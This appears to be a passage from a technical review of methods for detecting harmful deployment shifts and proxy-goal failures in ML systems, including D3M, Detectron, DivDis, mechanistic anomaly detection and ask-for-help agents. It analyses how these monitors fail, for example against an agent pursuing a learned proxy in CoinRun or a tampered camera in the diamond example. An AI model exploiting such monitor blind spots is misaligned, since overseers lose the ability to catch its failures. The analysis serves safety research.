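Detectron has to train new models for every batch it checks, which takes a lot of computation and requires access to the original training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which avoids both problems. D3M draws its alternative predictions at random from a probability distribution that it learns once, before deployment.

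The network's last layer is Bayesian. For each input $x$, it produces a normal distribution over the logits instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model's answer $\bar{y}$ is the class with the highest probability after averaging over this distribution. To generate an alternative answer $\hat{y}$, D3M draws logits from the distribution, converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, and draws a class from those probabilities. For a batch of $m$ inputs it does this $K = 5{,}000$ times and records the maximum disagreement rate,

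$$\phi = \max_{k \leq K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}^{(k)}_i \neq \bar{y}_i\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the alternative answer differs from the deployed model's and 0 otherwise.

Before deployment, D3M calculates this rate for 1,000 batches of held-out data from the training distribution. During deployment, it raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of those rates, where $\alpha$ is the intended false-alarm probability. After this calibration, the monitor needs only the network and the stored rates.

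Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three datasets, with $\alpha = 0.10$.

| Dataset | Detected with 10 inputs | With 20 | With 50 | With 100 | With 200 | False alarms on unchanged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | Below 10%, by selection |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | Below 10%, by selection |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | Below 10%, by selection |

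The false-alarm figures are only upper limits, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained with different random seeds until ten runs had a false-alarm rate below 10%, then averaged only those runs. They don't report the individual rates. They also chose the settings partly by how well D3M detected the harmful change, which a designer couldn't do for a change that hasn't happened yet. The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 patients.

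D3M's detection rates are broadly similar to Detectron's, but D3M had a 10% false-alarm limit, which makes detection easier. The figures that Nguyen and colleagues list for Detectron and the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for tests with a 5% limit.

A fourth dataset does include a benign shift. It contains records of more than 200,000 hospital patients, used to predict who will die within 14 days. A model trained on older records remained about as accurate on later ones, up to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. They present the alarm and detection rates only in charts. This is still better evidence about benign shifts than Detectron's experiments provide, but a gradual change in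 patient records may be much less noticeable than a new background colour.

D3M may not be exploring alternative models in the way its name suggests, however. Nguyen and colleagues found that logits drawn from the last layer mostly agreed with the deployed model. To get more disagreement, they draw a class at random instead of taking the most likely one, and adjust a temperature that makes the probabilities more or less even. At a temperature of 1, which they used for every dataset except Camelyon17, the chance that a drawn class differs from the deployed model's answer is exactly

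$$P(\hat{y}_i \neq \bar{y}_i) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x_i).$$

That is one minus the model's highest probability, and it determines how the disagreement rates behave because D3M draws separately for each input. D3M is therefore effectively a batch version of MaxProb, the rule of asking for help when the most likely answer isn't likely enough.

This equivalence may explain the good result on the hospital records, since a model's confidence needn't change when the records change gradually. It also means that D3M would probably not flag the change in CoinRun, where Trinh and colleagues found that the overall distribution of the agent's uncertainty hardly changed when the coin moved.

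### What D3M's guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M limits false alarms under benign shifts and detects harmful ones given enough data. The proofs cover an idealised version with two classes. It searches the set $H_p$ of all models in a given family whose error on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon_f$, the deployed model's error. The practical version replaces this search with random draws, which needn't come from models in $H_p$.

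Let $\epsilon_p$ be the highest rate at which any model in $H_p$ disagrees with $f$ on familiar inputs, and $\epsilon_q$ the highest rate on new inputs. The idealised monitor checks whether $\epsilon_q > \epsilon_p$. Under benign shifts, its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If $\epsilon_q > \epsilon_p$, the monitor detects the shift with high probability given a large enough batch. The monitor can fail if the deployed model is poor, because $H_p$ then includes other poor models that already disagree with $f$ on familiar inputs. A harmful shift may also leave $\epsilon_q$ no higher than $\epsilon_p$, and the monitor then can't reliably detect it, however much deployment data is available.

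The guarantee also depends on what counts as a harmful shift. Nguyen and colleagues define a shift as deteriorating if some model in $H_p$ disagrees with $f$ more often on the new inputs than on the familiar ones. This covers every shift that increases the error, provided that the right answers still follow the same rule and the family of models includes that rule. The true rule is then a member of $H_p$ that disagrees with $f$ more often on the new inputs. So for CoinRun, "get the coin" has to be in the set.

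The converse doesn't hold, because a model in $H_p$ may disagree with $f$ on new inputs where $f$ is right. For example, "get the coin, but only on training backgrounds" disagrees with $f$ when the background is new. Under the definition, the new background is then a deteriorating shift even though the agent plays as well as before, so the limit on false alarms doesn't apply to it.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition that would close this gap, but it can't be met when the distribution has changed. They require disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\kappa$ and the error on familiar inputs is $\epsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Disagreement between two fixed models is one such event,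 so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$, which is less than the condition requires. The guarantee is also only about disagreement, so it doesn't prevent alarms at harmless changes that let models disagree.

They acknowledge part of this problem. Most shifts count as deteriorating when the family of models is very flexible, but in a simple family, such as linear models, good performance in one region can determine what the model must do in another.

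### When the set is too rich

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same failure with a two-dimensional example. A line separates two classes perfectly, and it still classifies every point correctly when new data lie further to the right. A second boundary separates the training data equally well but then bends, giving many of the new points the opposite label. Detectron is designed to find such boundaries, so it would raise an alarm even though the deployed classifier makes no mistakes.

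They also used health survey data to measure how often this happens. They removed part of the data during training and gradually added it back during deployment, which produced both harmful and harmless shifts. They compared Detectron with their own method, which estimates the deployed model's errors.

| Size of the new batch | Harmful shifts detected by Detectron | Share of Detectron's alarms that were false | Harmful shifts detected by error estimation | Share of its alarms that were false |
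|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 3,500 | 98% | 60% | 67% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

A monitor can easily achieve a high detection rate by raising an alarm on most shifts. Amoukou and colleagues list 679 harmful shifts among 1,697 in what appears, from its size, to be the same set of shifts. If so, 60% of the shifts were harmless. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have detected every harmful shift, and 60% of its alarms would have been false. Detectron would have done hardly any better than such a monitor.

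Another result suggests that the rich set of models wasn't the only cause. The first 1,300 inputs in each test contained no shift, yet Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 tests on batches of 100 of these inputs, and 1,493 on batches of 1,000. At its usual 5% limit on false alarms, about 85 would be expected. When a batch comes from the training distribution, calibration should enforce that limit however flexible the critics are. The calibration must therefore have failed somehow in this experiment, perhaps because the supposedly unchanged batches differed from the data used for calibration. The results are a serious warning about using Detectron as it stands, but the two-dimensional picture is clearer evidence of a problem with disagreement itself.

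Restricting the set of models would reduce these alarms. Designers could prefer simple hypotheses, since "get the coin" is shorter than "get the coin, but only on training backgrounds". But a hypothesis that is simple for a person isn't necessarily simple for a network, and "move right" may be simpler than either. A preference for simplicity strong enough to remove the irrelevant hypotheses could also remove the intended goal.

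### When the set is too similar

If no model in the set has learned the intended goal, the models can agree while the system fails. Ordinary ensembles are prone to this because models trained the same way tend to learn the same proxy. If 1% of training runs on ordinary CoinRun levels produced an agent that pursued the coin, a set of five agents would have about a 5% chance of including one, and it would take 299 agents to raise that chance to 95%. The true percentage is unknown and could be lower.

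The available results are consistent with this. The ensemble that Czempin, Plaut and others tried in CoinRun did no better than asking for help at random, and the five guard models in the MOOD benchmark gave highly correlated scores. Neither experiment used models trained to disagree, so we can't infer from them how well a method like Detectron would do in those settings.

Deliberate disagreement can still fail if the critics lack the necessary features. In their comparison across 130 shifts and models, Marchant and colleagues built each critic by adding a trainable linear layer to the deployed model's frozen network. D3M also varies only the last layer. If a CoinRun agent's network doesn't represent the coin, no last layer can make a critic pursue it. Detectron can avoid this by retraining the whole network, but that takes much more compute and gives the critic more freedom to disagree about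 irrelevant things.

Detectron may also raise the alarm too late, like other batch tests, because it trains its critics on a batch that has already arrived. A fixed set of models avoids this delay because its members can disagree about a single situation. But building such a set in advance requires unlabelled examples of the situations to come, or some other source of diversity.

### Versions for classifiers and for rewards

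DivDis, a method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), builds a fixed set of classifiers from unlabelled examples. One network has several output heads, and each head learns to classify the labelled training data correctly. An additional loss makes the heads' predictions statistically independent on a collection of unlabelled new data. For heads $i$ and $j$, this loss is the mutual information between their answers,

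$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big),$$

which is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. A further term keeps each head from giving the same answer to everything. A few labels can then show which head is right.

In the earlier example with features A and B, a head that follows A and a head that follows B both fit the training data. The two features are independent in the new, unlabelled data, so the mutual information between these heads is zero and the loss favours learning one of each. If the unlabelled data came from training instead, the two heads would always agree, their mutual information would be one bit, and the loss would push the network towards some other distinction or make it less accurate.

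DivDis therefore doesn't need the name of the proxy, but it does need data in which the proxy and the intended goal already diverge. For CoinRun, designers would have to collect levels with moved coins, though they wouldn't have to label them. If those levels also had new backgrounds, the heads might differ in how they respond to the background and still not distinguish the coin from the wall. Adding heads would make it more likely that one follows the coin, but also that others follow something irrelevant. D-BAT, a related method that Marchant and colleagues describe, also trains an ensemble to agree on training data and disagree on new data. Its developers found that this diversity can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

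Inverse reward design applies a similar idea to goals. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose that the reward for a path is $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists features of the path and $w$ gives their weights. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average features of the behaviour they produce in training. The probability that $w$ is the true reward is then

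$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $\beta$ describes how carefully the designer chose, $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for the other rewards the designer could have written.

In the main example, a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt without thinking of lava, which then appears in deployment. The written reward is not reliable evidence of how the designer would value lava, so the plausible true rewards include some that penalise it heavily. The agent samples several of these rewards and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, which leads it around the lava.

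The same calculation can't tell the coin from the wall. If the two always go together in training, a reward for either fits the written reward equally well, and their relative probability stays where it started. (In CoinRun the written reward was right and the agent learned the wrong goal, so designers would have to apply the idea to the agent's training behaviour instead.)

When the coin moves, an agent that plans for both rewards doesn't always need to ask for help. It could touch the wall first and then walk back for the coin, because neither goal prevents the other. An agent choosing between felling the last tree and leaving it to regrow can't do both, so it would have to stop or ask.

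Caution about rewards has the same weakness as disagreement between classifiers. The agent would avoid harmless terrain that was missing from training, because some plausible reward penalises that too. The designers also have to supply the features in $\phi$. If they describe a path only by whether it reaches the wall, no reward in the set can depend on the coin.

### Asking whether an output arose in the usual way

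Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the way a system produces an output with the way it produced similar outputs in training. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center proposed it for cases where an output looks normal but has an abnormal cause. In their standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and a camera shows the diamond in place. In training, the camera shows the diamond because it is there. If someone tampers with the camera, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, and an ideal detector would raise an alarm. The designers need a trusted set of normal cases and access to the system's internal activations, but no description of the proxy.

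Results so far are uneven. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to answer differently depending on a cue in the prompt, such as a person's name. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

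A quirky model changes how it answers when the cue appears, but an agent with a learned proxy may not change how it chooses its actions when the proxy decouples from the goal. The CoinRun agent runs to the right past a moved coin for the same reason it ran right in training. A detector that examines how the agent chooses its actions would therefore find nothing unusual, even though the agent is failing.

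Langosco and colleagues found that the visibility of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate of the agent's future reward. If high estimates in training had depended on seeing a coin beside the wall, a high estimate at a bare wall would have had an unusual cause, which a detector might have picked up. To detect that reaching the wall no longer leads to getting the coin, the detector would have to examine the game, because that link is outside the network.

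## Can a few human answers separate harmful shifts from benign ones?

A person watching a CoinRun episode can see the agent run past the coin, even if nothing unusual happens inside its network. Designers could therefore use a broad detector to flag anything unusual and ask people about the flagged cases. They don't need to know the proxy beforehand, only to judge whether the system did the right thing. Their judgement supplies the intended goal, which the detector lacks. A few answers can be enough if failures are common among the flagged cases. They help much less if harmless changes outnumber failures, or if the first failure can't be undone.

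### Labelling the most distinctive examples

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check of this kind for classifiers. They train a separate network, called a domain classifier, to tell old data from new, using half of each dataset for training and the other half for testing. If it does significantly better than guessing, the data have changed. Someone then labels the new inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. Rabanser and colleagues treat the shift as harmful if the deployed model is much less accurate on these inputs than on old data.

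They report that this check separated harmful from benign shifts in their experiments. Estimating the model's accuracy on the new data required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of its inputs. A few labels can be enough when the error rate rises sharply. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on half of the top-ranked new ones. Labeling ten of those top-ranked inputs would then reveal at least three errors about 95% of the time, compared with about 1% if the error rate were still 5%.

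The ranking can bring a broken correlation to the top without anyone naming it. Given equal amounts of old and new data, an ideal domain classifier estimates the probability that an input $x$ is new as

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the new one. In the earlier example with features A and B, episodes with both features made up 50% of training and 25% of deployment, so they score 1/3. Episodes with only one of the features never occurred in training, so they score 1. Every top-ranked episode is one where A and B disagree, and a person who looked at a few would probably notice.

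A real domain classifier has to learn this from limited data. Rabanser and colleagues trained one that detected 21% of their artificial shifts from 100 images and 67% from 10,000. Shifts that affect few inputs are even harder to detect. When only a tenth of the images had changed, their best method detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 54% from 1,000. They suggest that methods for spotting individual outliers may work better in these cases.

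The most distinctive examples also may not be the harmful ones. Suppose 300 of 10,000 new CoinRun levels have an unfamiliar background and 20 others have a moved coin. Neither change occurred in training, so an ideal domain classifier gives all 320 levels the same top score. If someone labels ten of these levels, chosen at random, there is about a 52% chance that none has a moved coin, in which case the shift would look benign.

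### How many alarms someone has to examine

A detector that scores each episode separately produces a pile of alarms for people to examine. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 episodes are distinguishing, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It then raises 16 true alarms and 499 false ones, so only one alarm in 32 is true. (This detector is better than any of the unsupervised ones that researchers have tried in CoinRun.)

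The detector still greatly reduces the number of episodes a reviewer has to examine. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one distinguishing episode, a reviewer choosing at random would have to examine about 1,390 of the full 10,000 episodes, but only about 87 of the 515 flagged ones. On average, the reviewer finds the first true alarm after examining 30 flagged episodes. That episode may reveal which correlation has broken, and the designers can then build a narrow monitor that compares the coin with the wall. That monitor could also catch the four distinguishing episodes that the general detector missed.

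False alarms often share a cause. Suppose 300 of the 499 come from one new background, and the designers teach the detector to accept it, much as a language-model monitor learned to accept Swahili from 20 harmless examples.

| | Original detector | After accepting the new background |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 499 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3.1% | 7.4% |
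| Alarms examined to reach the first true one, on average | 30 | 13 |

The correction removes nearly 60% of the work, but it's safe only if the background was harmless in every episode where it appeared. Suppose four of the 16 true alarms were episodes with both a moved coin and the new background, and the detector flagged them only because of the background. Accepting the background would silence those four too. Someone who checked 20 of the 304 alarms with that background would have a 76% chance of seeing none of the four, and would need to check about 160 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A few answers can show what usually causes an alarm, but they are weak evidence that the cause is always harmless.

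### Replacing the labels with an error estimator

In some applications, nobody can supply labels in time. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Amoukou and colleagues therefore train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from an input how wrong the deployed model will be. The estimator only has to give the worst cases higher scores most of the time, even if it predicts the size of each error inaccurately.

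They use labelled data to choose two thresholds, one for true errors and one for estimated errors, and select inputs whose estimated error exceeds the second threshold. They choose the pair that selects as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping low-error ones below 20% of the selection.

In deployment, the monitor tracks how often it selects an input. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if it selects $x$ and 0 otherwise. Amoukou and colleagues present their more sensitive test as a comparison of two bounds on the share of inputs that are both selected and truly high in error. The terms containing true errors cancel, however, so after $t$ new inputs $x_k$ and $n$ labelled old ones $x_i^0$, the monitor raises an alarm if

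$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} S(x_k) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i^0) > \epsilon_{\rm tol} + w_t + 2w_n.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\rm tol}$ is the increase that the designers tolerate, and $w_t$ and $w_n$ are margins for sampling error. The margin $w_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at all times at once, so the monitor can check after every input while keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a limit the designers choose.

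The simplified form shows that the monitor depends heavily on the estimator. It detects that the estimator has started predicting higher errors, and the labels matter only because they were used earlier to choose the thresholds. The limit on false alarms assumes that the share of wrongly selected inputs doesn't rise in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in about half of their tests, and that the rise in the others was often below one percentage point. A new background that raised the estimator's predicted errors without affecting the deployed model would violate the assumption.

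They compared this method with a simpler one that tracks the average estimated error.

| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tabular datasets with artificial shifts | Share above the threshold | 83% | 11% |
| | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| US census data from other states and years | Share above the threshold | 48% | 1.9% |
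| | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

These are good results for estimators that explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors on the tabular datasets. But the 83% measures agreement with a labelled version of the method, because the researchers counted a shift in those experiments as harmful if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors.

The data used to train the estimators matters even more. In the tabular tests, the researchers removed most or all of certain subgroups from the deployed model's training data and brought them back in deployment. They seem to have left those subgroups in the estimator's separate training data, so it could learn from labelled examples where the deployed model failed. In another experiment, a classifier of celebrity photographs did badly on blond men because of a spurious correlation. The estimator trained on a random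 share of the photographs, which would have included some blond men. For the census data, the estimator trained only on the deployed model's own state and year, and the detection rate was much lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this fits the suspicion that estimators are better at recognising the kinds of failure that appeared in their training data.

An estimator trained while the proxy still matches the goal perfectly has no examples of the two diverging. In CoinRun, it could learn that saws are dangerous, but ordinary levels wouldn't teach it that a coin on a ledge is dangerous too. It might even learn that a clear path to the wall means success, and so share the agent's proxy.

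A steady supply of true labels can correct such an estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labelled inputs with many that another model labels. If $\ell$ is the loss, $f$ the deployed model, $y$ a true label and $\tilde{y}$ a machine-made one, their estimate of the average error in a batch is

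$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(f(x),\tilde{y}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big[\ell(f(x),y) - \eta\,\ell(f(x),\tilde{y})\big].$$

The first sum runs over $N$ unlabelled inputs and the second over $n$ labelled ones. The second sum measures the error the machine-made labels introduce, and $\eta$ sets how much weight those labels get. The estimate is right on average however bad the labels are, so Zhang and colleagues can limit false alarms without assuming anything about the model that produced the labels. If that model shares the proxy and always agrees with $f$, the losses computed from its labels are all zero, and the estimate reduces to the average error on the labelled inputs. The monitor then detects the failure no sooner than it would with human answers alone.

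Both methods track an average, so they are poor at finding rare failures. The 20 distinguishing episodes in 10,000 would raise the average error by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even with 10,000 labelled old episodes, the simplest margin for sampling error (from Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence) is 1.2 points. Tighter margins exist, but a designer would probably tolerate a 0.2-point rise anyway. If one of those episodes could be disastrous, the monitor has to assess each episode separately.

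### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a guarantee for an agent that decides at every step whether to ask a mentor for help. The mentor has a fixed policy and shows the agent the right action whenever it asks. The agent never sees a reward, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe (any error that can't be repaired) happened, but not how likely it was. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

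The algorithm keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies, and each step goes as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too different, it asks, follows the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

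The third step relies on an assumption that they call local generalization. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $y$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For some constant $L$ and any two situations,

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

An action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as what the mentor would choose here. If the agent acts only within a distance $r$ of such a situation, a wrong action adds at most $Lr$ to the risk. The random questions limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. Multiplying these two limits gives the bound on total risk.

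The agent asks a human whenever it lacks a close precedent for its action, whatever made the situation unfamiliar, so nobody has to name a proxy. Harmless novelty also triggers questions, but the agent stores the answers and eventually stops asking about the same novelty.

The designers must instead supply a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way of measuring similarity. The family must have limited capacity. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, any agent whose share of questions falls to zero can face an environment where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, where the agent can't learn anything about the right action in one section from the others. The agent can't ask in every section, so it has to guess in the rest.

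The similarity measure is the harder requirement to meet for a learned proxy. Suppose moving the coin changes 1% of the pixels and a new background changes 60%, each by the same amount. The image with the new background is then nearly eight times as far from the training images, in Euclidean distance, as the image with the moved coin. An agent cautious enough to ask about the coin would also ask about the background, and each answer would cover only very similar images. If the limit were looser, the agent would find many close precedents for moving right and run past the coin. The theorem still holds in that case, but $L$ is so large that it guarantees little.

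*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem using X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two as very different. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest precedent, not the reasons for it, but the paper compares computing that distance perfectly to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. So the guarantee doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but it does require a measure that already separates distinguishing situations from ordinary ones.

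The agent in the theorem also learns its policy from the mentor's answers. If designers put the same distance check around an already trained CoinRun agent, the bound on the harm from each mistake would still hold, but the bound on the number of mistakes would not, because that agent would keep moving to the right.

### What the guarantee costs in many dimensions

The number of questions depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To have a precedent within distance $r$ of every point in a space of width 1, the agent needs on the order of $(1/r)^n$ answers. With $r = 0.1$, that means about ten answers in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps, the added risk of catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks at least as fast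 as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithms. Here are those two powers of $T$ after a million steps.

| Dimensions | Factor for the share of steps with a question | Factor for the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

These factors show how the bounds scale, not how often an agent would ask. In ten dimensions, halving the first factor would take about four trillion times as many steps. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions, although a good description of a CoinRun level would need far fewer.

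The later paper improves the first factor to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, or 0.53 in ten dimensions after a million steps, but still describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. Starting with a set of recorded examples would probably help considerably, according to the paper, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. For a learned proxy, though, recordings from ordinary training levels would leave out the situations where the proxy decouples from the intended goal.

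### When the first error can't be undone

Diagnosing a broken correlation after an alarm prevents an irreversible error only if the agent stops before making it. In the census experiment, the shift began at input 3,300 and the better monitor raised its alarm at input 3,727 on average, 427 inputs later. A company could correct bad income predictions made during that delay, but the same delay would be too long for an agent performing operations that can't be undone.

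Under the alarm budget, combining stopping with diagnosis can greatly raise the chance of avoiding every error. Suppose that each of the 20 distinguishing episodes would end in an irreversible error unless the agent stopped, and that the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all 20 is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Now suppose that the agent waits at every alarm while someone examines it, and that the first true alarm leads to a reliable monitor for the broken correlation. Only the first distinguishing episode then depends on the general detector, so the chance of avoiding every error rises to 80%. The agent would make about 29 needless stops before the first true alarm. If it kept working during the diagnosis, it would meet another distinguishing episode every 500 episodes on average.

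The remaining 20% is the chance that the general detector misses the first case. Human answers can't reduce it, because nobody is asked about a case the detector misses. Designers could reduce it by lowering the alarm threshold, but the agent would then stop more often.

Irreversible errors also affect how researchers measure success. Many guarantees compare an agent with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent that had cut down every tree in a forest that can't regrow would count as performing perfectly from then on, since no action could earn more reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and acts independently, so the lost trees count against the agent on every later step. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step still goes to zero, even without resets.

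That proof assumes the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act. A robot arm can hold a cup still while it waits, but a car in motorway traffic can't pause, so its designers would also need a fallback that is safe until someone answers.
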